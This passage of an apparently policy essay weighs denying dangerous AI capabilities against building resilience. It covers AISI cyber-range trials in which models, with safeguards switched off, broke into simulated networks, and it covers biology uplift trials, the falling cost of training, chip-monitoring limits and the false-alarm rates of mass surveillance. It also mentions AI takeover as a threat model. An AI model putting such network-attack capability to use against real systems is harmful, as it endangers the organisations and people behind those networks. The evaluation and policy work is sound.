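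Toner supports both ways of gaining time. She approves of companies keeping their newest models private while open equivalents arrive months or years later, and is happy for others to call this nonproliferation. She also wants better forecasts, and praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

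She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want something similar. When she presses them, they often turn out to expect such fast progress that denial would matter only briefly, and to worry at least as much about AI taking over. They may talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. She thinks they therefore appear to be demanding a permanent and highly invasive system that they do not want.

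Toner concedes that adaptation could fail. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she does not like humanity's chances. A new technique might also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She says her argument does not apply to AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than they are. Her case against denying AI to terrorists is therefore compatible with MIRI's case for a halt.

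### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan make a broader argument about government power. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling dangerous products. They use three marks to judge how extraordinary an intervention is:

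- It restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips modest, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. The ban on publishing virology models would have the first two marks, but not the third if legislatures approved it. The first mark is awkward to apply to contagious pathogens, because waiting for demonstrated harm could mean waiting for the pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan allow precaution but require a stronger justification for it when a less restrictive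 remedy would work, so the case for the ban depends heavily on whether resilience would work.

They also think denial is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it has been enforceable only because it is so hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. In their view, AI has no equivalent, and if cheaper training methods defeated the policy, the damage would be greater wherever governments had neglected other defences. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three barriers, but a small actor can get past all of them once someone publishes dangerous weights.

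Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of strong controls to say what limits they would set. Without such limits, the two expect the same demands for power to return with each new technology, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years.

Some supporters have named limits. MIRI's draft specifies exact thresholds and says it would be wrong to monitor home computers. Hendrycks and colleagues would control only companies, chips and published weights. These are real answers, but as dangerous projects shrank, there would be pressure to loosen the limits, and neither plan explains what its supporters would do if respecting them no longer kept people safe.

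History only partly supports the fear of endless escalation, because governments sometimes retreat, though they can't be relied on to do so. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also eventually gave up its restrictions on encryption software. But terrorism with dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite this as an expansion that people accepted.

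They propose instead to fund AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and to extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. For biology, they propose funding better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps by trying to misuse AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments haven't already built this resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can often do it alone. This explanation is convincing, but it is a problem for their proposal, which depends on a government doing what they say it does badly.

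### How good AI has become at attacking networks

Defenders also have to outmatch attackers whose tools improve quickly. The best public measurements of this improvement come from Britain's AISI, which builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for models to break into.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
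| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network that would take a person about 20 hours. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* examined how long a task, measured in expert working time, a model could complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months,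 and the next two leading models improved faster than even that trend.

Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder than the earlier ranges, which contained flaws for the model to find. Nobody deliberately planted a way into this one. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's agency for defending computer networks, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, and AISI did not expect any public model to succeed in 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two succeeded in every run they finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

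The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. AISI says, in a passage quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a real attacker would have to get in and then avoid or outpace defenders. The result is strong evidence that AI can find its own way through a well-built network, but it does little to show that AI can do so while competent people fight back.

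Real attacks are also becoming more common. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of that rise could reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI. One attack that month disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said AI appeared to have enabled it, but the investigation was unfinished. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the recent wave of attacks exploited old weaknesses with tools that did nothing an ordinary attacker could not do, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before.

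The case for outmatching attackers depends on three claims, any of which could be false on its own: that defenders get the best models before attackers do, that they can use those models in time, and that successful defence is possible at all.

### Whether defenders get the best models first

According to Anthropic, about 50 partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find their first 10,000 serious software flaws in a month. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

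In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its figures. Anthropic says that publishing details before the flaws are fixed would help attackers, which is reasonable but means outsiders have to take a lot on trust. In AISI's independent tests, Mythos Preview was ahead at attacking a whole network, completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 16 for the next best model. Attacking a network is a different skill from finding flaws in code, so Schneier and AISI could both be right.

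Most defenders were not partners in Project Glasswing. In June, two months after the launch, BT became the first British company to confirm that it had joined, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. That brought the total to about 200, far fewer than the number at risk. In one year, the NCSC warned 8,500 organisations that somebody might have broken into their systems.

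Leaving most organisations out does less harm than one might infer from those numbers. If Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates it is safer, so it makes sense to start with companies whose software many others use. But this does little about weaknesses specific to one organisation, such as a forgotten server or an employee who gives away a password. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual report began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The schools, hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about have many such weaknesses and few people to fix them.

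Defenders without access to the best models could still use weaker ones that anyone can buy. When AISI tried several recent models on its own systems, every one found something worth patching. So for many organisations, a shortage of staff and money is probably a bigger obstacle than lack of access to the best model.

The first claim is therefore true only for a selected group and a limited time. Diario TI reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027. If so, they will match it between one and thirteen months after AISI published it.

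### Whether defenders can use them in time

Finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, and 75 had been fixed, or about 14%. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. People also had to check each report, since a model can be wrong about whether a flaw is real or how serious it is. Independent reviewers confirmed about 91% of the flaws they examined as real, but only 62% as serious.

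Those figures were early, and fixes normally take up to 90 days, but later figures are not much better. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's ledger after five months and found that fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer and only 202 had been fixed. Anthropic expected its scans to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws. Fixing that many at the same pace would take roughly eight years, though some developers fix flaws without announcing it and the pace may improve.

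Companies that fix their own code can move much faster than volunteers who receive unexpected bug reports, because they have staff and a direct interest in the repair. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool based on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Even then, a fix protects only people who install it. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, and AI has made it cheap to exploit that information, as Anthropic's trial of a smaller GLM-5.3 showed. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in internet-connected systems within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A bank may manage that, but a water company with equipment it cannot switch off probably will not. The NCSC advises taking old systems offline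 if nobody can patch or monitor them.

This is the weakest part of the case for outmatching. Five months was long enough for a few well-staffed companies to do a great deal, but far too short for the rest of the economy. A longer delay would help only if maintainers and infrastructure operators had the money and staff to use it.

### Whether defence can win at all

The case for optimism about software is that a program has a limited number of flaws, its owners can examine it more closely than an outsider can, and one fix can protect every user. Anthropic expects that developers will eventually catch most flaws before release, making hacking much rarer. Firefox is an early test. After Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in the browser, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81, though some may have been in new code. This suggests that one round of fixes is not enough, and that defenders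 may have to search again with each generation of models.

Defenders also don't need to keep every attacker out. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, says Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. If the team notices the intruder early, it can cut off the affected machines. During the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, regular benefit and pension payments continued as normal. In most cyberattacks, defenders can succeed by keeping essential services going and restoring the rest from backups.

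MIRI's team doubts that this approach will work for every technology, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives three reasons. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attack however long defenders have to prepare. Others may eventually favour defence but leave a dangerous period before defenders catch up, for example when AI can attack infrastructure that nobody has yet used AI to secure. And superintelligence could create new dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology or new forms of psychological manipulation. The team thinks it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

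The second reason now has good evidence behind it, since the backlog of unpatched software has created such a dangerous period. The prediction about new technologies is much less certain. If ten dangerous technologies were coming and each independently had a 20% chance of defeating every defence, the chance of at least one doing so would be 89%, but it would be only about 10% if each had a 1% chance. MIRI's team does not estimate these chances, so "overwhelmingly likely" rests on its judgement of what superintelligence could do.

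Its plan would not remove the need to adapt either. Hospitals would have to secure their networks against attackers using existing open-weight models with or without an international agreement.

### Biology

The best experiment on how much AI helps a would-be biological attacker is a trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus in a laboratory. Roughly four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

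The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. So few people completed the whole sequence that the researchers would probably have missed even a doubling of that success rate.

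The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It came only months after OpenAI warned that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices, which suggests that tests of a model's knowledge can overstate what people can do in a laboratory with its help. But the trial did not test 2026 models, which might be better at diagnosing a failed experiment or guiding someone through a long project. It also did not study trained biologists, or a committed group with a year to practise.

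Having the best AI first matters less for defending against biological attacks than for defending software. A better model may speed up vaccine design, but testing, production and delivery would still take time. Masks, air filtration and disease monitoring would help even if attackers had the same model as defenders. But these measures take years to put in place, so a head start of a few months would be of little use unless most of the work had already been done.

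The first and third claims therefore look different in biology. Attackers may find AI less useful because so much of the work is physical, but if an attack succeeds, defenders cannot send everyone a patch. Nobody yet knows whether vaccines, masks and clean air could contain a pathogen designed to spread, and the novice trial provides no evidence on that question.

### What defence costs in liberty

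Stronger defence also involves watching people, although it is often presented as a way to avoid surveillance. The NCSC advises organisations to know who owns every connected system and to monitor continuously for suspicious activity. To detect the use of a stolen password, security software may need a record of when the employee usually logs in, from where, and which files they open. If every school, hospital and small business followed this advice, the monitoring would cover most people who use a computer at work. Scher's proposals would put some AI researchers under similar workplace monitoring, but he considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people need watching.

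The monitoring is also less threatening because each employer keeps records of its own network, usually to find intruders, and nobody has to decide which research is allowed. But an employer could use the same records to find a union organiser or a whistleblower. Governments would collect more information too. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, though the reports would mostly be about organisations rather than individuals.

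In biology, Toner wants to monitor and screen access to important materials and services, and Kapoor and Narayanan want to track dangerous materials and screen DNA orders. These measures would mostly affect biologists and their suppliers. They are also a form of denial, since they are meant to keep something dangerous away from attackers. They are more promising than a permanent ban on a model because a supplier has to make and deliver a DNA order, while anyone can copy a file. Disease monitoring intrudes more on ordinary life because it may involve collecting health information about people who have never ordered from a laboratory supplier.

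Giving defenders a head start also requires somebody to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, and its Cyber Verification Program lifts some safeguards for security professionals doing legitimate work. These checks collect the same kinds of personal information as a policy of denial would. They would also have to continue for as long as AI kept improving, because outmatching attackers this way means denying them each new model for a short time while a trusted group uses it first.

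The greatest danger to liberty comes from a defender who has to stay dominant. A model that can find flaws to fix can usually find flaws to exploit, so the best-equipped defenders would also be the best-equipped attackers. A spy agency among them would be tempted to keep some flaws secret for its own use. Open-weight models might give everyone else some protection against such a defender, but the strategy depends on those models remaining weaker than the defender's. Backups, masks and better ventilation avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to have a more powerful AI than everyone else.

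## How quickly dangerous AI shrinks below what chip monitoring can see

Much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and colleagues, MIRI's team and Toner is about how small a dangerous project can become. Inspectors can leave ordinary people alone if such a project needs thousands of chips, but not if it needs only one gaming computer.

### Training a model, copying one and adapting one

Someone who wants a dangerous model can train one from scratch, get hold of weights somebody else trained, or train an open-weight model further.

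Training a model from scratch takes by far the most computing. At the efficiency MIRI's team assumes, 16 H100s would need about six years to perform the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. A small group would not need to do this, because DeepSeek published the weights. Downloading them takes no AI chips, and running them takes chips only while the model is in use.

Adapting a model falls somewhere in between. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for MIRI, Scher guesses that the developers of most recent models used less than a tenth as much computing for later training as for the first stage. For DeepSeek-V3, a tenth would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about seven months' work for 16 H100s. That figure is for a company building a general product, and an attacker who wants one narrow skill could probably manage with much less. A single technique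 applied after the first stage usually helps as much as 5 to 30 times more training would, according to an estimate cited in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research institute Epoch AI.

| Route | Computing needed | What an inspector might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Often thousands of chips for weeks | A data centre, its power use, a large purchase of chips |
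| Copying weights and running them | One gaming chip to a few data-centre chips | An ordinary purchase or a short rental |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Usually under a tenth of the original training | Perhaps a longer rental |

Chip monitoring is therefore well suited to finding people who train large models, but not people who use them. Still, somebody has to train a model before anyone else can copy it. As training gets cheaper, more organisations can produce a dangerous model, and any of them might publish it or lose control of it.

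### How fast training gets cheaper

The usual figure, a threefold fall each year in the computing needed for a given performance, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses over 200 results on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, from models built between 2012 and 2023. The computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. After an update to the data, the interval for the yearly fall widened to between 1.5 and 64 times.

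Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure. They gave each of 179 models a single capability score, C, based on its results across 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is the FLOP used in training, k is how much a model gains from extra computing, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared Meta's Llama models, because each Llama family contains several sizes trained in the same way. Any improvement that extra computing could not explain counted as a rise in b. They put k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, so the computing needed for a fixed score falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

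The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a yearly fall by a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the factor ranges from 1 (no fall) to 50.

For denial, the more relevant number is how much computing other developers need to match what the leaders have already done. Scher calls reductions in that amount catch-up progress and leaves open whether it is faster than progress at the frontier. Followers know the goal is achievable, and they can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, but Scher included them because an attacker would have no reason to avoid distillation.

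Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher measured how quickly the least computing anyone had used to train a model to a given score fell, for several scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights he chose was 60-fold. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family, and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training computing. The newer model was more expensive to run, however, because it wrote much longer answers.

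Scher's results for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, and one commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took that spread as proof that the method was unreliable. The commenter added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer "reasoning" models partly replace training with more computing per answer. These are good objections to the precise numbers, but the two made similar forecasts of how much the computing needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall in the year after its release in September 2025. The commenter predicted a fall of about 13 times and Scher about 20. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20 times a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

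Anson Ho, the lead author of both earlier papers, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" in his article for Epoch AI. His guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Separate sources support some lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times between six and eight months, though one measures the cost of running models.

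Some evidence also suggests that small developers benefit less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared older and newer ways of building language models at different sizes. At 10^16 FLOP, the total improvement might be only 20 times, while extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives more than 20,000 times. Most of the gain came from switching to the transformer and better balancing model size against the amount of data, both of which help large runs more than small ones. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. The study also did not test better data, which Ho thinks may explain most of the progress. Because an attacker with 16 H100s could do runs far bigger than any tested, the study gives reason to doubt the fastest estimates but does not provide a reliable alternative.

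### What happens to a 16-chip limit

MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Suppose that when this limit takes effect, 16 chips are just too few to train some dangerous model in the time an attacker is willing to wait. If the computing needed to train that model falls by a factor of r each year, the limit would have to fall to 16/r^t chips after t years to stay equally strict. It would reach a single chip when t = log 16 / log r.

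| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time until it reaches one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's and Scher's own ranges | 8 | 4 | 4 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | Scher, median | 1 | 0.06 | 1 year |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 0.3 | 0.004 | 8 months |

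A limit well below one H100 would begin to cover high-end gaming computers. The rates differ by a factor of 30, but the time until this happens differs by only a factor of six because the yearly declines compound. So uncertainty about the rate matters less than it first appears, unless the true rate is close to 1.

The example assumes that the attacker trains from scratch and that the rate stays constant and applies to small clusters as well as large ones. It also assumes that a benchmark score is a fair measure of danger. That last assumption may exaggerate the problem, since laboratory novices with AI help did no better overall in the 2025 trial than those with the internet alone.

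Other simplifications make the limit look more durable than it would be. An attacker willing to wait four times as long needs only a quarter of the chips. Chips also improve, and the amount of training computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the computation needed for the same training also fell threefold each year, the chips would cost about $33,000 after two years. If it fell sixfold each year, they would cost about $8,000.

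Progress may also come in bursts. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare design changes. A regulator might leave the limit alone for several years, then suddenly have to cut it to a fraction after people had bought the chips.

But an effective denial policy could slow the decline. Scher's rates come from years when developers could learn from strong models that others had published or offered to customers. If the strongest models were secret, distilling them would be much harder.

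### Whether a limit on chips would stop the research

The 16-chip limit could stay where it is if methods stopped improving. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, so limiting chips might slow their progress enough to keep the limit effective. To test this, Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft, estimated how much computing went into the original research paper for each of 36 innovations used to develop Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

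About half of the algorithmic advances Barnett studied would have been possible with eight H100s, and about half with no more total computing than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The researchers who invented the transformer ran their experiments on one machine, whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Together, the experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's draft would start monitoring a training run. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Scher considers clusters of around eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

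Barnett included only published successes, so his count leaves out all the computing that researchers spent on ideas that failed. It also leaves out most of the later work to check that each idea helps a large model. This second omission is serious because many ideas fail that check. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that lots of them "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

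Research also needs more and more computing. In Barnett's data, the computing behind each innovation grew about 2.5 times a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If his trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will require about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A 16-chip limit would then block far more research than his historical figures suggest. But the researchers he studied had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly. Under a strict cap, talented researchers would stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for methods that work well on small clusters, and this search might lead them to discoveries that make the cap obsolete.

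The need to test ideas at scale helps an authority that is trying to stop superintelligence. Anyone pushing the frontier has to confirm that a method works in a very large training run, and a cluster big enough for that test is easier to detect. This helps much less against a small attacker who wants last year's capabilities on fewer chips. The attacker needs only a method that works at the scale they can afford, and they can test it at that scale. They may not have to do any research themselves, as long as universities and companies keep publishing theirs.

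### How soon anyone can download and run a comparable model

Most small attackers would wait for somebody to publish a suitable model. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its earlier analysis had put the gap at three months. The gap is longer for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months before. That is close to the five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its report on GLM-5.3.

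Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to tests they have already seen. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. Part of the difference may be an artefact of hosting, because private testers often use outside companies to run the open models, and those companies may not run them properly.

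These lags depend on what a few developers decide to publish. If they all kept their best models private, the lags would grow, but one developer that kept publishing would be enough to keep them short. The number of developers who could do so rises as training takes less compute. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, then after two years 16 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in eight months instead of six years. If it fell sixfold a year, they could do it in two months. At that point a university department or a small company could train and publish such a model, and a ban on publishing dangerous weights would have to cover every organization able to do this.

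The largest open-weight models still need several data-centre chips to run well. But in 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, a shorter lag than the couple of years in Toner's account. The comparison relied mainly on exam questions, a composite index and users' votes. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. None of those measures tests whether a model on a gaming chip could carry out a long attack on a company network. They do suggest that it could answer difficult scientific questions, which a user could ask without anyone else knowing.

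The cost of running models is falling as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, which is already far too little for a cloud company to notice. If prices for such attacks fell at the estimated rate, a comparable run would cost $17 to $34 a year later.

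### Training spread over many sites

Limits on cluster size also depend on large training runs happening in one place. Developers usually put the chips together because the chips exchange data constantly, and connections inside a building are much faster than connections between cities. Researchers have been working on methods that need less communication. Barnett's examples are DiLoCo, a method from 2023, and the methods used to train INTELLECT-1, a 2024 language model. He warns that progress here could seriously challenge rules that limit training above a certain scale, and recommends finding out how much computing it takes to develop such methods.

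Spreading a project across many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so it hides the project better from satellite images and electricity records, which reveal large buildings, than from a registry of who owns each chip. A lone attacker gains little from it, but a state hiding a large project could gain more, as could a large group of volunteers who each contributed a few chips. The volunteers would be especially hard to find because none of them would own anything unusual. MIRI's draft would restrict research on ways to spread projects out, but enforcing that restriction would again require finding out what researchers are working on.

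### Who has to be watched when chips are not enough

Monitoring confined to large data centres can keep a fixed capability away from small attackers indefinitely only if AI training methods stop improving, or at least stop spreading, and the weights of dangerous models stay secret. Inspectors in data centres cannot enforce either condition. Half of the innovations Barnett studied could have been developed on equipment that inspectors could not reliably find, and one employee with a copy of the weights can release them without using any AI chips.

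Enforcement therefore shifts from machines to people, but the number of people could vary enormously. Keeping weights secret mainly requires watching a few thousand employees of AI developers. Holding back new methods requires watching perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. If either effort fails, denying the capability would require searching private computers, and almost anyone could be a suspect. MIRI's team accepts monitoring researchers to avoid such searches. That choice is reasonable only for capabilities that nobody has published yet, because watching researchers does not remove models that people have already downloaded.

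Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal puts off the problem for longer because it relies on guarding suppliers, and today there are few. Falling costs erode that advantage too, by allowing more developers to train dangerous models. If each developer has a 1% chance per year of losing or publishing such a model, the chance that none gets out in a year is about 90% with ten developers but 37% with 100. A government could try to keep the number down by requiring a license to train a capable model, but unlicensed projects would become harder to find as they shrank.

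This reasoning would be weaker if algorithms improve slowly for small projects. Repeating Gundlach and colleagues' experiments at 10^20 FLOP and above, with modern data, could test that. If the compute required fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year at the sizes a small group can afford, the 16-chip limit would take nearly seven years to fall to a single chip, and governments could rely on data-centre inspections for much of that time.

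It would also help to know how much catch-up progress depends on distillation. If developers could not match a strong model with little compute unless outsiders had been able to query it, restricting access to models would achieve much of what restricting research would, and the case for monitoring researchers would be much weaker. The evidence so far does not separate the effects of distillation from those of independent research, because almost every strong model has been available to outsiders in some form.

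Published weights would matter less if developers could leave a dangerous skill out of a model so that restoring it would be expensive. Companies could then release general-purpose models without giving attackers the skill they need. A useful test would be to give skilled people a published model and a realistic budget, and see whether they could restore the missing skill.

Finally, some attacks might require so much computing to run the model that an attacker would have to rent a large cluster, which a cloud company could notice. Hacking does not seem to require that much, judging by how little the attack on Zero Energy cost. It is unknown whether designing a new pathogen would take much more computing than hacking.

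## What mass monitoring has caught, and what it has cost

When inspecting chips is not enough and a government has to search among people instead, its success depends heavily on how rare the violators are.

### False alarms when violators are rare

Suppose a government monitors a million people, 100 of whom are breaking the rules. Its test catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (These figures are invented.) The test would flag 99 violators and about 10,000 other people, so only about 1% of the people flagged would be violators.

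In general, if a share p of the group is breaking the rules, and the test flags a share s of violators and a share f of innocent people, then

share of alarms that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If a test catches nearly every violator, about half its alarms are correct when the share of innocent people it flags (f) equals the share of people who are violators (p). Here, that would mean reducing f from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

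Monitoring a few thousand specialists instead of the public produces far fewer false alarms because there are fewer people to flag. But each alarm is more likely to be correct only if violators are more common among specialists than among the public.

| Group watched | Violators in the group | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 members of the public | 100 | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
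| 5,000 specialists | 100 | 99 | 49 | 67% |
| 5,000 specialists | 10 | About 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 5,000 specialists | 1 | About 1 | 50 | 2% |

If only specialists can do the forbidden work, all 100 violators are in the smaller group, and monitoring that group works quite well. Research that pushes the frontier of AI is roughly like this. But if anyone can download a dangerous model, most violators are outside the group, and the government misses them no matter how good its test is.

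A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Testing the 10,000 people on the list again with equal accuracy would leave 98 violators and about 100 innocent people. In practice the mistakes overlap. A vaccine researcher who sets off one filter by asking about a dangerous virus will probably set off the next for the same reason.

If each alarm took a day to investigate, 40 investigators could clear the whole list in a year. Covering the entire US population would take about 14,000. A rich country could afford that many, so money is not the main obstacle, but they would spend 99% of their time on people who had done nothing wrong.

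### Choosing which mistakes to make

Most monitoring systems give each person or message a score, and officials decide how high it must be before they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this choice is a problem even for a dictatorship. If it sets the threshold low, it punishes many innocent people and makes enemies of them, but if it sets it high, it misses real opponents.

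The invented test shows how steep the trade-off can be. Assume that the scores of innocent people and of violators form two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to give the original error rates at a middle threshold. Among the same million people, moving the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Violators caught, out of 100 | Innocent people flagged | Chance of catching all 100 |
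|---|---|---|---|
| High | 82 | 100 | Practically zero |
| Middle | 99 | 10,000 | 37% |
| Low | Almost always all | 175,000 | 99% |

If one missed attacker could cause a catastrophe, the government needs the low threshold, which puts more than one person in six under suspicion.

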